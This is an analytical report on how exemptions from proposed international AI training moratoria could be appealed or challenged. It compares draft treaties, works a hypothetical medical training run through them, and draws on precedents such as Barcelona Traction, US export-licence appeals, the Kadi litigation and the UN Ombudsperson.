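# Appeals and Challenges to Exemptions from an AI Training Moratorium

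## What is an exemption from an AI training moratorium, and who might contest one?

An exemption from an AI training moratorium is permission to carry out a training run that the moratorium would otherwise forbid. The moratorium is an agreed ban on training AI models above a stated size, either for a fixed period or until its members accept that certain conditions hold. No such ban is in force, but several groups have published draft treaties, and the more detailed ones allow an international review body to exempt particular runs or kinds of run. A developer might contest the refusal of its request, and a government might contest an exemption granted to a rival.

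### What the ban covers

Training is the stage in which a developer adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by passing data through specialised chips for weeks or months. The drafts largely do not restrict inference, which is the use of the finished model. They measure a training run by its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a "Moratorium Threshold" measured this way. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) developed the idea at much greater length in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think that AI far more capable than humans could wipe humanity out.

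Under their scheme, training below 10^22 FLOP needs no permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's state must report the run beforehand and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Training above 10^24 FLOP is banned. Further training of an existing model has a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP, and any model older than the agreement counts as existing. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps these figures.

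An exemption lifts the ban for one training run, or one class of runs, and leaves it in place for all others. Approval of a run in the middle band is not an exemption, because the agreement already allows such runs once the inspectors are satisfied. Changing the limit itself is not an exemption either, because the change would apply to everybody. Training over the limit without an exemption would be a serious matter, since the drafters treat any unauthorised training over the limit as an attempt to build superintelligence.

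### Why drafters leave room for exemptions

FLOP is a crude measure of danger. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. Nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous either, so they set the limit low. It is below the compute used to train some models that were already public in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 (roughly 4×10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (roughly 5×10^24 FLOP).

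A limit that low will catch some harmless work, because training a model that only reads pathology slides can take as many operations as training a general chatbot. Scher and colleagues therefore allow "carveouts", their word for exemptions, and name safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as candidates. Safety evaluations can need an exemption because testers sometimes have to train a model further to learn what a determined misuser could get out of it. The exemptions probably have a diplomatic motive as well. The drafters modelled their proposal on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers its members the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology along with the restrictions.

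Another design builds the exemption into the hardware. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a ten-year "hardwired" pause. Two of them told Nautilus that factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Three members of the group wrote in Mint that they would still permit "internationally governed scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared work. Under that design, disputes would be about which projects get into a preserve.

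Some people who favour a ban want no exemptions at all. The forum post *A few comments on the proposed treaty*, by someone who had helped to draft a treaty on compute caps, argues for "Zero exceptions" wherever the limit is set. If the limit is so low that crossing it is certainly safe, countries will want to cross it for critical projects of their own. If it is high enough that nobody can be sure, crossing it is unsafe for everyone, including a trusted international consortium.

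That argument is strong against exemptions based on who the applicant is. It seems weaker against exemptions based on what the model is for, since a narrow medical model may be safe at a size where a general one is not. But exemptions of the second kind require reviewers to tell a narrow model from a general one before training starts, and the drafters chose to count FLOP because nobody can reliably make that forecast. Much of what a refused developer or a suspicious state would want to dispute is whether the reviewers forecast correctly.

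### The position at the start of December 2026

Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist. According to Nautilus, the American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

The companies have moved further than the governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, a leading developer, called in September for slower gains in capability. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the US committee that screens foreign investment notes that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt certain controls and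 audits, but that nothing in the text legally compels them to do so.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposes US legislation to slow it down. Anthropic has also put off the main training of its next model from November until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on the same day OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

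Amodei proposes something close to a licensing system, in which the government could block a training run that poses an unacceptable risk, subject to "a well-defined administrative process" that would prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports giving the government this power but doubts that this process would solve the problem, because contested judgment calls "seem intractable to avoid" while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by a negotiated slowdown with China.

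Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called on lawmakers to "pause advanced AI development with urgency", VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported in late November. According to the same article, Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries agreed in September to start a dialogue on AI. By 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing the dialogue as established, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The announced plan is for the two countries to warn each other of serious AI incidents and exchange testing practices. Trump and Xi also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though VOA notes that no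 written statement after the talks included this. None of these measures limits training, so there is not yet a moratorium from which anyone could be exempt.

A small working exemption exists inside one company. Anthropic says it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later ones more capable. Safety, security and alignment work is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides which work qualifies. Anthropic has begun to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, who may be able to see how it makes those decisions. Competitors and foreign governments have no procedure for disputing them.

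### The example run

Suppose a moratorium limits training to 10^24 FLOP, and a developer in one member state wants to train a medical model from scratch with 5×10^24 FLOP, about as much as gpt-oss-120B took. The developer has a cluster of 2,048 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, which Scher and colleagues put at 989 trillion FLOP per second at half precision. Training never reaches that peak because chips wait for data and for each other, so assume the cluster achieves 40% of it.

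- Peak speed: 2,048 × 989×10^12 ≈ 2.03×10^18 FLOP a second.
- Achieved speed: 0.40 × 2.03×10^18 ≈ 8.1×10^17 FLOP a second.
- Duration: 5×10^24 ÷ 8.1×10^17 ≈ 6.2 million seconds, or about 71 days.

The run would pass 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, in under four hours. It would pass the limit after a little more than 14 days, and the remaining eight weeks of training would be lawful only under the exemption. With four times as many chips at the same utilisation, the developer would finish in about 18 days, leaving much less time for anyone to object.

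This is a small project by industry standards. William Fithian, one of the researchers behind the hardwired pause, told Nautilus that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the developer's chips would cost about $64 million, which a large hospital group or a drug company could afford. But the cluster is 128 times their draft's monitoring threshold, so the developer could not lawfully run it unmonitored.

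A run at five times the limit would also produce more capable models over time. Historically, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. If that continued for two years, a run of 5×10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 4.5×10^25 FLOP to train today. Scher and colleagues also propose restrictions on research, which are meant to slow this trend. An exemption that looked modest in the first year could still be a poor precedent for the third.

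### Who could contest what, and when

An appeal is the applicant's request that another body reconsider a refusal, a condition or a delay. A challenge is an attempt by anyone else to stop, suspend or reverse an exemption. For the medical run, the possible contests look like this:

| Who | Against what | When | What they would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant (appeal) | Refusal | After the decision, before any training | A fresh decision from another body |
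| Applicant (appeal) | Condition, such as weekly copies of the half-trained model for inspectors | Before the run, or during it if the review body adds the condition late | A lighter condition |
| Applicant (appeal) | Delay | Before approval | A decision by a fixed date |
| Applicant's government (appeal) | Refusal, condition or delay | Before approval, or during the run after an order to pause | The same remedies, with diplomatic pressure behind the request |
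| Another state (challenge) | Proposed grant | Before approval | Refusal or stricter conditions |
| Another state (challenge) | Grant already made | During the run | Suspension or withdrawal |
| Another state (challenge) | Breach of conditions | During the run or afterwards | An inspection, a halt, or limits on use of the finished model |
| Competitor (challenge) | Grant or breach of conditions | Before approval or during the run | Withdrawal, or failing that an equal exemption for itself |
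| Civil society (challenge) | Grant or breach of conditions | Before approval if the request is public; later if an insider speaks out | Published reasons, an investigation, reconsideration |

These parties have a motive to contest an exemption, but they may not have standing, which is the right to bring a particular case. Under a treaty between states, competitors and campaigners have the weakest claim to standing.

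The applicant and its government appear separately because their interests can differ. Under the scheme of Scher and colleagues, the state reports a training run and is responsible for it. If the developer's own ministry dislikes the medical project, or would rather use its goodwill for another company's request, it may never forward the application. The review body then has nothing to decide, and the developer's dispute is with its own government under national law.

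Timing changes what a successful challenge can achieve. Before approval, a state that objects to the medical run can prevent it. On day 30 the developer has a model partly trained with about 2×10^24 FLOP, twice the limit, so an order to stop training does not settle what happens to the copy on its disks. After day 71 the model is complete, and whoever has its parameters can use it on a far smaller cluster than the one that trained it.

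### A wrong grant and a broken condition

Governments that distrust each other are likely to confuse the complaint that the review body was wrong to grant an exemption with the complaint that the developer is breaking the exemption's conditions, even though the two need different evidence.

In the first complaint against the medical run, a rival state argues that a model of this size, trained on all of the medical literature and a lot of general text, will be a capable general model whatever its owner calls it. The evidence is in the application: the planned data, the training code, the FLOP estimate and the reviewers' reasoning. The developer may have done everything it promised, and an inspection of its data centre might reveal nothing relevant. If the rival state is right, the review body is at fault, and the natural remedy is to withdraw or tighten the exemption.

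The rival state's complaint may instead be about the developer's conduct under a properly granted exemption. It may believe that the developer has secretly added computer code to the training data, or that it will continue training past 5×10^24 FLOP. The application can't settle either point, so someone has to examine the data, the logs and the saved copies of the model, which requires access to the site and probably to trade secrets. In such a case the developer is at fault, perhaps along with the government that should have supervised it, and the remedy is a halt or a penalty. The exemption could remain in force if the developer corrects its conduct.

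States and developers both have reasons to blur the difference between contesting the grant of an exemption and alleging a breach of its terms. A government that unsuccessfully opposed an exemption may allege a breach because that allegation gives its inspectors access. A developer accused of a breach may correctly answer that the review body approved the project, but approval doesn't show that the developer followed the terms. Even a proven breach is weak evidence that the original decision was wrong, unless the reviewers had good reason to expect it.

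Some problems fit neither complaint. Suppose that on day 40 a routine test shows that the medical model has become good at breaking into computer systems, though the developer has kept every condition and the reviewers judged sensibly on what they knew in advance. Scher and colleagues would let their technical body pause a run when monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", without finding anyone at fault. The developer would still lose its schedule, and would have as strong a motive to appeal as if the review body had refused the exemption at the start.

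## What do the draft agreements say about contesting a decision?

Two published drafts are detailed enough to show how somebody would contest an exemption. One is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other is an agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, which repeats much of the treaty's wording. A council of 15 states votes on exemptions under the treaty, whereas the United States and China each have a veto under the two-power agreement.

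Neither text gives a refused developer an appeal, requires reasons for a refusal, or sets a rule for a training run that is already under way when another state challenges it. Some of these gaps may exist only because the drafts are unfinished. The book treaty's drafters describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law" and leave many details to annexes they have not fully written. But they did include clauses on the disposal of broken chips and on asylum for whistleblowers, so appeals were probably not a priority.

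| | Book treaty | Two-power agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Run above 10^24 FLOP | Two thirds of a 15-member council must agree | The technical body may exempt it, unless the United States or China vetoes |
| Run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The agency reviews it | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
| Reviewers do not answer | The run may start after 30 days, unless the agency takes more time | The run may not start |
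| Appeal | By states, against excessive delay | None |
| Access to the file on a declared run | The agency only, unless it finds a violation | The technical body, the United States and China |

### Votes in one text, vetoes in the other

The book treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency, with a conference of all member states, an Executive Council and a technical staff under a Director-General. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain) always sit on the Executive Council, and the conference elects the other ten members for two-year terms. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto. An exemption also seems to require the Director-General to find that the activity is safe. The wording is loose, though, and this requirement may apply only to activities other than the named examples, which include medical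 technology.

A two-thirds vote of the 15 members requires ten votes, so any six members can block an exemption, but neither the United States nor China can do so alone. The ten elected members could exempt a run over the objections of all five permanent members. If the threshold is instead two thirds of the members present, seven votes would be enough at a meeting with the minimum attendance of ten.

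Raising the limit for everyone would take less support than exempting one training run. The Director-General can propose a higher limit, and a simple majority of the members present and voting can accept it. With minimum attendance, that is six votes. A government that lost a vote on its exemption might therefore do better to lobby the Director-General for a higher limit, though this is presumably unintended.

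The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has no conference of member states. Its Executive Council starts with the United States and China, who may later admit others. A Coalition Technical Body authorises exemptions, and any Council member can veto its decisions. The text sets no deadline for the veto, so read literally, it would let China accept an exemption for an American run and then veto it on the fortieth day of training. Used this way, the veto would work as a challenge, and a more powerful one than anything in the book treaty, but only Council members have it.

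American and Chinese inspectors can also stop the run, because both must approve in writing every run above 10^22 FLOP. On a plain reading, that includes runs with an exemption. The inspectors also check that the training code uses only techniques from an approved list. An applicant whose method is not on the list would have to get the list changed first, and either government could veto the change.

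### The single appeal

The only appeal in the two drafts is half a sentence in the book treaty, and it covers delays in reviewing training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which the limit already allows. Before such a run starts, the developer's government sends the agency the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and gives agency staff supervised access to the data. If the agency has not responded after 30 days, the run may go ahead, which lawyers call deemed approval. But the agency can extend the period any number of times by giving notice that it needs more time. States "may appeal excessive delays to the Director or the Executive Council."

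The text does not define "excessive" delay. The Director-General heads the staff who are causing the delay, and neither the Director-General nor the Council has a deadline for deciding the appeal. It is also unclear whether a state that won would get its approval or only an instruction to the staff to work faster. Developers cannot use the procedure, and states cannot use it to challenge a refusal or a burdensome condition.

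The 30-day rule and the appeal are both in the paragraph on runs below 10^24 FLOP. Exemptions above that limit are covered in a separate paragraph, which sets no deadline, provides no appeal, and does not explain how to apply. So the book treaty's one procedural protection seems not to cover the cases that need it most. It still has some value in the middle band, because an agency must send a notice each time it wants longer, and so has to acknowledge the delay.

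Scher and colleagues dropped both the deemed approval and the appeal, and do not explain why in their commentary. They probably dropped deemed approval because it makes little sense where two rival governments must each consent. A country would lose its say over a run if its inspector fell ill or was waiting for instructions from home. Under their text, a run is on hold until both inspectors sign.

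Private researchers and companies can approach the international body directly about one subject, the limits on research. Article VIII of both drafts restricts research that would make AI more capable or easier to train in secret. A Research Controls division must answer questions from "researchers or organizations" about where the boundary lies, and may move it at their request. This is close to a right of petition, but it does not extend to training runs. The two-power agreement also allows research on particular applications, such as medical diagnostics, as long as it does not advance general abilities. A medical developer could therefore get a clear answer that its research is lawful but have no way to contest a refusal of the training run that the research needs.

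### Article XI, the disputes procedure

Article XI is almost identical in the two drafts. Any member state may raise a concern about how the agreement is working, whether an ambiguous situation or a suspected breach by another member. That state notifies the other state and copies in the Director-General and the Executive Council. The other state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days.

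If that does not settle the matter, the complaining state can ask the Council to help adjudicate, including through an inspection. The Council shares any relevant information it has. It can also have the technical staff compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. If it finds a violation, it may impose extra monitoring or restrictions, make the offending state give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. It may also recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres.

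The drafters adapted this from the 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives a state up to ten days to clarify a doubt. Scher and colleagues halved that because AI moves quickly, and they think even five days may be too long. They hope the process is fast enough that governments will wait for a ruling before attacking each other's data centres. The Convention's disputes article also encourages states to take cases to the International Court of Justice, but neither draft copies that part.

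A procedure designed to prevent a war over suspected cheating works reasonably well when a state alleges a breach of an exemption's conditions, but badly when it argues that the exemption itself was a mistake. A rival state could probably start the process, since any "concerns regarding the implementation" of the agreement qualify. But a run that the review body has authorised is not a violation, and the Council can act only if it finds one. Under the book treaty, the state would also be asking the Council to condemn its own decision, made by a two-thirds vote.

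Neither text requires a Council member to stand aside when its own conduct, or that of one of its developers, is in dispute. This matters little in the book treaty, where the member has one vote of 15. In the two-power agreement, all "proactive" Council decisions need consensus. That presumably includes finding a violation, so the United States could block a finding against an American training run, and China could block one against a Chinese run.

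The five-day clarification is also the closest thing in the drafts to a duty to give reasons. The clauses on force require a state that attacks another's data centre to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, but an inspector who blocks a model for reading pathology slides does not have to give reasons.

### The medical run under both drafts

Suppose the developer of the 5×10^24 FLOP medical model is Canadian. Under the book treaty, Canada would need the Director-General's support and, if the threshold is based on the whole Council, ten votes. If six members vote against the exemption, Canada has no appeal, but it can ask again. Elections replace half of the ten elected members each year, so a later Council might be more favorable.

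The developer could also shrink the project. A run of 9×10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth of the planned training, would stay under the limit. It would take the developer's cluster about 13 days, after a review that lasts 30 days unless the agency extends it. Or the developer could adapt an existing public model with up to 10^23 FLOP, which would take the cluster a day and a half. Only the developer could judge whether either model would be good enough, and the Council would not have to consider that question.

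If the exemption passes, a rival state that wants to challenge it needs to know what the developer is doing. The agency is not allowed to share information about a declared run unless it decides that the run violates the treaty, in which case it must inform every member. Council members would presumably learn something from the vote. Other states would have to rely on their own intelligence services or on published information.

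If a rival complains under Article XI during the run, the cluster performs about 3.5×10^23 operations, or 7% of the project, in the five days Canada has to reply. A cluster four times as large would perform 1.4×10^24 in that time, which is more than the ordinary limit for a whole run. After that, the Council has no deadline. Neither draft requires training to stop in the meantime, although the technical staff may separately order a pause if monitoring shows worrying abilities.

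The limits can also change while a run is in progress. Both drafts let the Director-General change the training limits immediately, for thirty days, if waiting would pose a security risk. The developer of the smaller 9×10^23 run could find on day ten that its approved project had become unlawful. Neither draft has a transitional rule for such a case or a procedure by which the developer could object.

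Under the two-power agreement, Canada has no vote. The technical body must authorise the exemption, an inspector from each of the two powers must sign it, and either Washington or Beijing can veto it. If the Chinese inspector refuses to sign, Canada could raise a concern with China under Article XI and would be entitled to a clarification within five days. It could then go to the Council, but China sits on the Council and must agree to any decision.

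An American developer would be in a better position, since the United States could hold up Chinese training runs until China relented. The drafters may expect this reciprocity to keep refusals between the two powers reasonable. Canada would have no similar leverage unless it joined the Council.

The same applies when Canada is the challenger. If China and the United States both accept an exemption for an American company, Canada may write to the US government and receive a clarification. The Council may also invite non-members to its deliberations and share sensitive information with them, but they cannot vote, and Canada has no right to an invitation.

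### Why the later drafters preferred vetoes

Scher and colleagues never compare their agreement with the book treaty in their commentary, so any account of why the design changed is partly guesswork. They do defend the new design, arguing that power over the agreement should reflect that no such agreement can work without the United States and China, and that requiring fewer signatures makes the rules quicker to adjust. The technical body can act fast because a veto comes after its decision. A consensus rule makes it harder for short-term political pressure to loosen the limits.

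Distrust is also a large part of their argument. They expect each power to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they give each its own means of checking, including access to everything the technical body knows. A vote would not reassure the two powers in the same way. Under the book treaty, ten elected states could authorise a run that both Washington and Beijing considered dangerous, and it is hard to imagine either agreeing to that.

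The drawback is that the system favours refusal, and more so with every country that joins the Council. Suppose each member independently has a 10% chance of opposing a given exemption. With two members holding vetoes, the exemption survives 81% of the time, with five 59%, and with 15 only 21%. Under the book treaty's rule of ten votes out of 15, it would pass more than 99% of the time. Real governments do not decide independently, and they trade favours, so the true figures would differ. But adding members with vetoes has a very different effect from adding members to a vote, and Scher and colleagues leave open how many states will eventually join.

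They might reply that refusing a harmless run would deprive the world of one medical model, a far smaller loss than the catastrophe that could follow from permitting the wrong run. *The Closing Window* (2026), which uses their agreement as its model regime, gives a further reason for caution. If somebody created a catastrophically dangerous system, states would have to monitor the use of AI as well as its training, down to small clusters that could run the system. A wrong exemption could therefore lead to surveillance in countries that had no part in granting it.

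This argument is much weaker for a run just above the limit than for one far above it. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10^24 FLOP because they expected models trained at that scale with 2025 algorithms to be safe, and they wanted a margin for later progress. The medical run is only five times that size. Under their text, it could face the same unexplained veto as a run at a hundred times the limit, where such a veto is easier to defend.

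A better objection to appeals is that the appeal body would know no more than the inspectors. In a talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged how hard it is to tell benign AI activities from dangerous ones. That is a good reason not to let a second panel casually overrule the first, but inspectors should still explain a refusal, since a developer who knew their concerns might be able to change the data or the training method to address them. The agreement already lets inspectors "require modifications", so they would often have to reveal some of their thinking anyway.

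### What other proposals provide

Under the hardwired pause, which would end the production of training-capable chips, an exemption would mean a place in a scientific preserve. In Mint, three proponents describe the preserves as internationally governed and the work in them as "declared, transparent", but they do not name a governing body or say what a rejected project could do. Transparency would at least let other states see what was running without having to accuse anyone of a breach.

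The same plan would create a second kind of decision to contest, the approval of models for use. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the philosopher Wesley Holliday, one of the plan's proponents, explained that manufacturers could build the new chips to run only approved models. Approval could matter more to most companies than access to a preserve.

Other designs avoid the problem by allowing no exceptions. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for slowing American developers. The first is a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models. One way to enforce it would be to make companies spend all their computing power on serving outside customers, which would leave no chips for an exempted run. The proposal treats this as a stopgap until the government has a system that allows training to resume, and disputes about particular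 runs would presumably start then.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers the related problem of when to relax the limit for everybody. Finke assumes an agreement between the NATO countries and China and recommends that it last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, subject to the member states' approval. If the states could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

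Finke's reasons for leaving the final decision to governments also apply to exemptions. A council of experts might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the states that appointed it, and states that foresaw this would be less willing to join. Finke also expects people to game any condition. Companies would try to satisfy it whether or not they served its purpose, and others might try to keep the restrictions in place after the danger had passed. Exemptions would probably be gamed in similar ways, with developers relabelling general models as medical ones and rivals finding fault with models that really were medical.

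A government that cannot win a dispute may consider withdrawing from the agreement. Finke would allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. Both drafts require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. No government would give up its clusters over one medical model, so threatening to withdraw would have little effect in a dispute about a single exemption.

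The plans also differ in what happens when governments fail to agree. A lasting deadlock would end the restrictions under Finke's plan, but under the two-power agreement the limit would not change and the refused run would still be prohibited.

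## To whom could a refused developer appeal?

Treaties normally give rights to states, so a developer refused by the review body would have to persuade a government to take up its case, which is called espousal or diplomatic protection. The government would be asserting its own right, so it could settle the claim, trade it for something else or drop it without asking the developer.

The Barcelona Traction case of 1970 is the standard warning about relying on a state to bring a company's claim. The company supplied electricity in Spain, was incorporated in Toronto and, according to Belgium, belonged mostly to Belgians. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948. Canada protested to Spain for some years and then stopped. Belgium sued Spain instead, and the International Court of Justice rejected its claim by 15 votes to one, because the right to protect a company belongs to the state where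 it is incorporated. That state alone decides whether to act, how far to go and when to stop.

AI developers can be just as spread out across countries. Suppose the developer of the medical model is a Canadian company that rents its cluster in Norway and has American investors. Norway would probably have to report the run, Canada would have the right to bring the claim, and the investors would have no say.

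Canada might well decline. As with forwarding the application, it may prefer to save its goodwill in Washington and Beijing for something else, such as a supply of chips. Its officials may privately think the refusal was right. If they argue that a narrow medical model is safe at five times the limit, every other government can use the same argument for its own companies, including ones Canada does not trust. A serious claim might also mean showing foreign officials the training code. Domestic courts seldom help when a government declines. In the 2002 case of Feroz Abbasi, a British detainee at Guantánamo Bay, the English Court of Appeal accepted that the Foreign Office had to consider a citizen's request for help but would not order it to act.

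A refused developer could avoid depending on its government's goodwill by contesting the refusal at home, if national officials made or enforced it, or by going to an international body that hears cases from private parties.

### The home route: American export licences

A moratorium would need national officials to handle applications. In the United States, an obvious candidate is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports of sensitive goods, including advanced AI chips. Its officials already make security judgments about technology, often on secret evidence.

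Several agencies review a licence application, and an Operating Committee deals with their disagreements. The applicant can speak at an open session of the committee. According to BIS's *Operating Committee (OC)*, the agencies learn the chair's decision within 14 days on average, and an agency that disagrees has five days to take the matter to a higher committee. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2006), that committee had 11 days to decide by majority vote. The head of a dissenting agency then had five days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, as chair of a review board. BIS's *Procedures for processing license applications* requires officials to resolve every application within 90 days of registering it or send it to the President.

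Only agencies can escalate a case in this way. If the Defense Department wants a refusal and the chair would approve, the department can escalate the case. If the chair refuses and no agency objects, the company has to wait for the formal decision and then file its own appeal.

BIS's *Appeals and Judicial Review* (Part 756 of the export regulations) covers that appeal. Any person "directly and adversely affected" by a BIS decision can ask the Under Secretary to reconsider it. The appeal must arrive within 45 days of the date on the notice. The company sends a full written statement and can request an informal hearing, which the Under Secretary may refuse. The Under Secretary has no fixed deadline but must decide within a "reasonable time" and give reasons in writing. The refusal stands in the meantime unless the Under Secretary grants a stay.

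The Under Secretary runs the bureau that made the first decision, so the same organisation reconsiders it at a higher level. Some of the harshest measures are outside this procedure. For instance, a company cannot use it to get off the Entity List, the government's list of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American goods.

The Under Secretary's decision is final, and courts have little power to review it. Normally a company that loses before a federal agency can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside decisions that are arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence. But the U.S. Code exempts most export-control functions from that act, and PolicyRisk's *Administrative Procedure* lists sections 701 to 706, the ones on judicial review, among the exempted provisions. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded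 the powers Congress gave them. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile maker, made the second argument after BIS put it on the Entity List, and in 2022 a federal appeals court declined to suspend the listing. If a case reaches a judge, the government can submit classified evidence that the company never sees.

In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises on procedure, concluded that the same exemption in an earlier statute was unnecessary and that Congress should repeal it. However, it wanted court review designed to put as little strain as possible on foreign policy and national security. Congress kept the exemption when it rewrote the law in 2018.

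If American officials refused an American version of the medical run, this route would work, because the Under Secretary could reverse them and approve the run. But under Scher and colleagues' two-power agreement, the run would also need a Chinese inspector's signature, which no American official can supply.

### Annulment in the EU courts

A company in the European Union would have a better chance of getting a judge to hear its case. It has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision that an EU institution has addressed to it, or one that concerns it directly and individually. The court can annul a decision for lack of competence, a serious procedural fault, a breach of the treaties or misuse of power. The Court of Justice hears appeals on points of law.

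This route covers only the acts of EU institutions. In Europe, national governments issue export licences, so a company refused by a German ministry would go to German courts. Filing does not suspend the decision, although the judges may order a suspension. If the company wins, the institution, not the court, makes the new decision. It must not repeat the fault, but it can reach the same result for better reasons.

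If the institution was only carrying out an international decision, the judges must first decide whether they can review it. The EU courts spent most of a decade on that question in Yassin Kadi's case.

### The Kadi litigation

In October 2001, a committee of the UN Security Council added Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list of people linked to Al-Qaida and the Taliban. All UN members then had to freeze his assets, and the European Union did so two days later by regulation. Nobody showed Kadi the evidence or gave him a hearing. Only a government could ask the committee to remove him from the list, and any member of the committee could block the request.

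Kadi asked the EU courts to annul the regulation as it applied to him, and lost in 2005. The judges reasoned that the EU had to carry out a Security Council resolution, so reviewing the regulation would mean reviewing the Security Council. They thought they could check the Security Council's decisions only against the few rules that no state may ever depart from, and they found no breach.

The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in September 2008. It held that EU courts must check every EU act against fundamental rights, including an act that implements a Security Council resolution. The Court said it was reviewing only the EU's regulation, so an annulment would not call into question the resolution's force in international law. It found that the EU had violated Kadi's rights to a hearing, to judicial protection and to property. It annulled the regulation as it applied to him and to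 Al Barakaat, a foundation in Sweden whose appeal it heard together with his. However, it left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct the violations.

The European Commission then obtained a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, read his reply and put him back on the EU list in November 2008. He sued again. In September 2010 the General Court annulled the second regulation too, because Kadi could not effectively answer vague allegations without seeing any of the evidence. The Commission, the Council of the EU and the British government appealed.

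In December 2009 the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to receive petitions from people on the list. Kadi petitioned, and in October 2012, while the appeals were pending, the committee removed his name, nearly 11 years after adding it. The Court of Justice still decided the appeals, and dismissed them in July 2013. It required somewhat less of governments than the General Court had. They need not disclose all their evidence, and a single sufficiently detailed and substantiated reason can justify a listing. But it found each reason against Kadi either too vague or unsupported by evidence.

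The developer of the medical model could use the first half of this precedent. If the EU carried out the moratorium by regulation, and the Commission refused the run because the international review body had refused it, European judges would probably not simply accept the review body's decision. They would expect someone to have told the developer the reasons for the refusal and considered its reply.

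The second half would help a refused developer much less. The regulation that named Kadi was the only thing in EU law that froze his money, so annulling it released the money, at least on paper. The developer faces a ban that applies to everybody. If a court annulled the refusal, the developer would still have no exemption, so the run would remain illegal. To get further, it would have to attack the training limit itself as disproportionate, and a judge is unlikely to strike down a limit that governments adopted to prevent a catastrophe.

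Kadi's larger effect was probably on the UN. European governments had to choose between disobeying their own courts and disobeying the Security Council, which gave them a strong reason to support a fairer procedure at the UN. This may be a reason for the drafters of a moratorium to write an appeal into the treaty, since national courts may otherwise create their own, with different rules in each country.

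### The Ombudsperson for the ISIL and Al-Qaida list

Anyone on the ISIL and Al-Qaida sanctions list can petition the Ombudsperson directly, at any time and without a government's support. The Ombudsperson spends up to four months collecting information from states and then two months in dialogue with the petitioner, usually including an interview. Both periods can be extended. The Ombudsperson then reports to the sanctions committee, which has the same 15 members as the Security Council, and recommends keeping or removing the name.

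At first, a recommendation could not remove anyone from the list unless the committee agreed unanimously. In June 2011 the Security Council reversed the rule. Under the new rule, called reverse consensus, if the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions on that person end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all its members agree within that time to keep them. As an exception, a committee member can ask for the question to go to the Security Council itself, where the permanent members have vetoes. No government appears to have done so, and the committee does not seem to have ever united to override a recommendation for removal.

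The UN Office of the Ombudsperson reported that, of the first 100 cases the committee decided under the full procedure, 70 petitioners succeeded and 30 failed. The successful petitions took 65 individuals and 28 entities off the list. By 26 September 2024, the Office had accepted 111 petitions since it opened and completed 108, with no new petitions in the previous six months (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2024).

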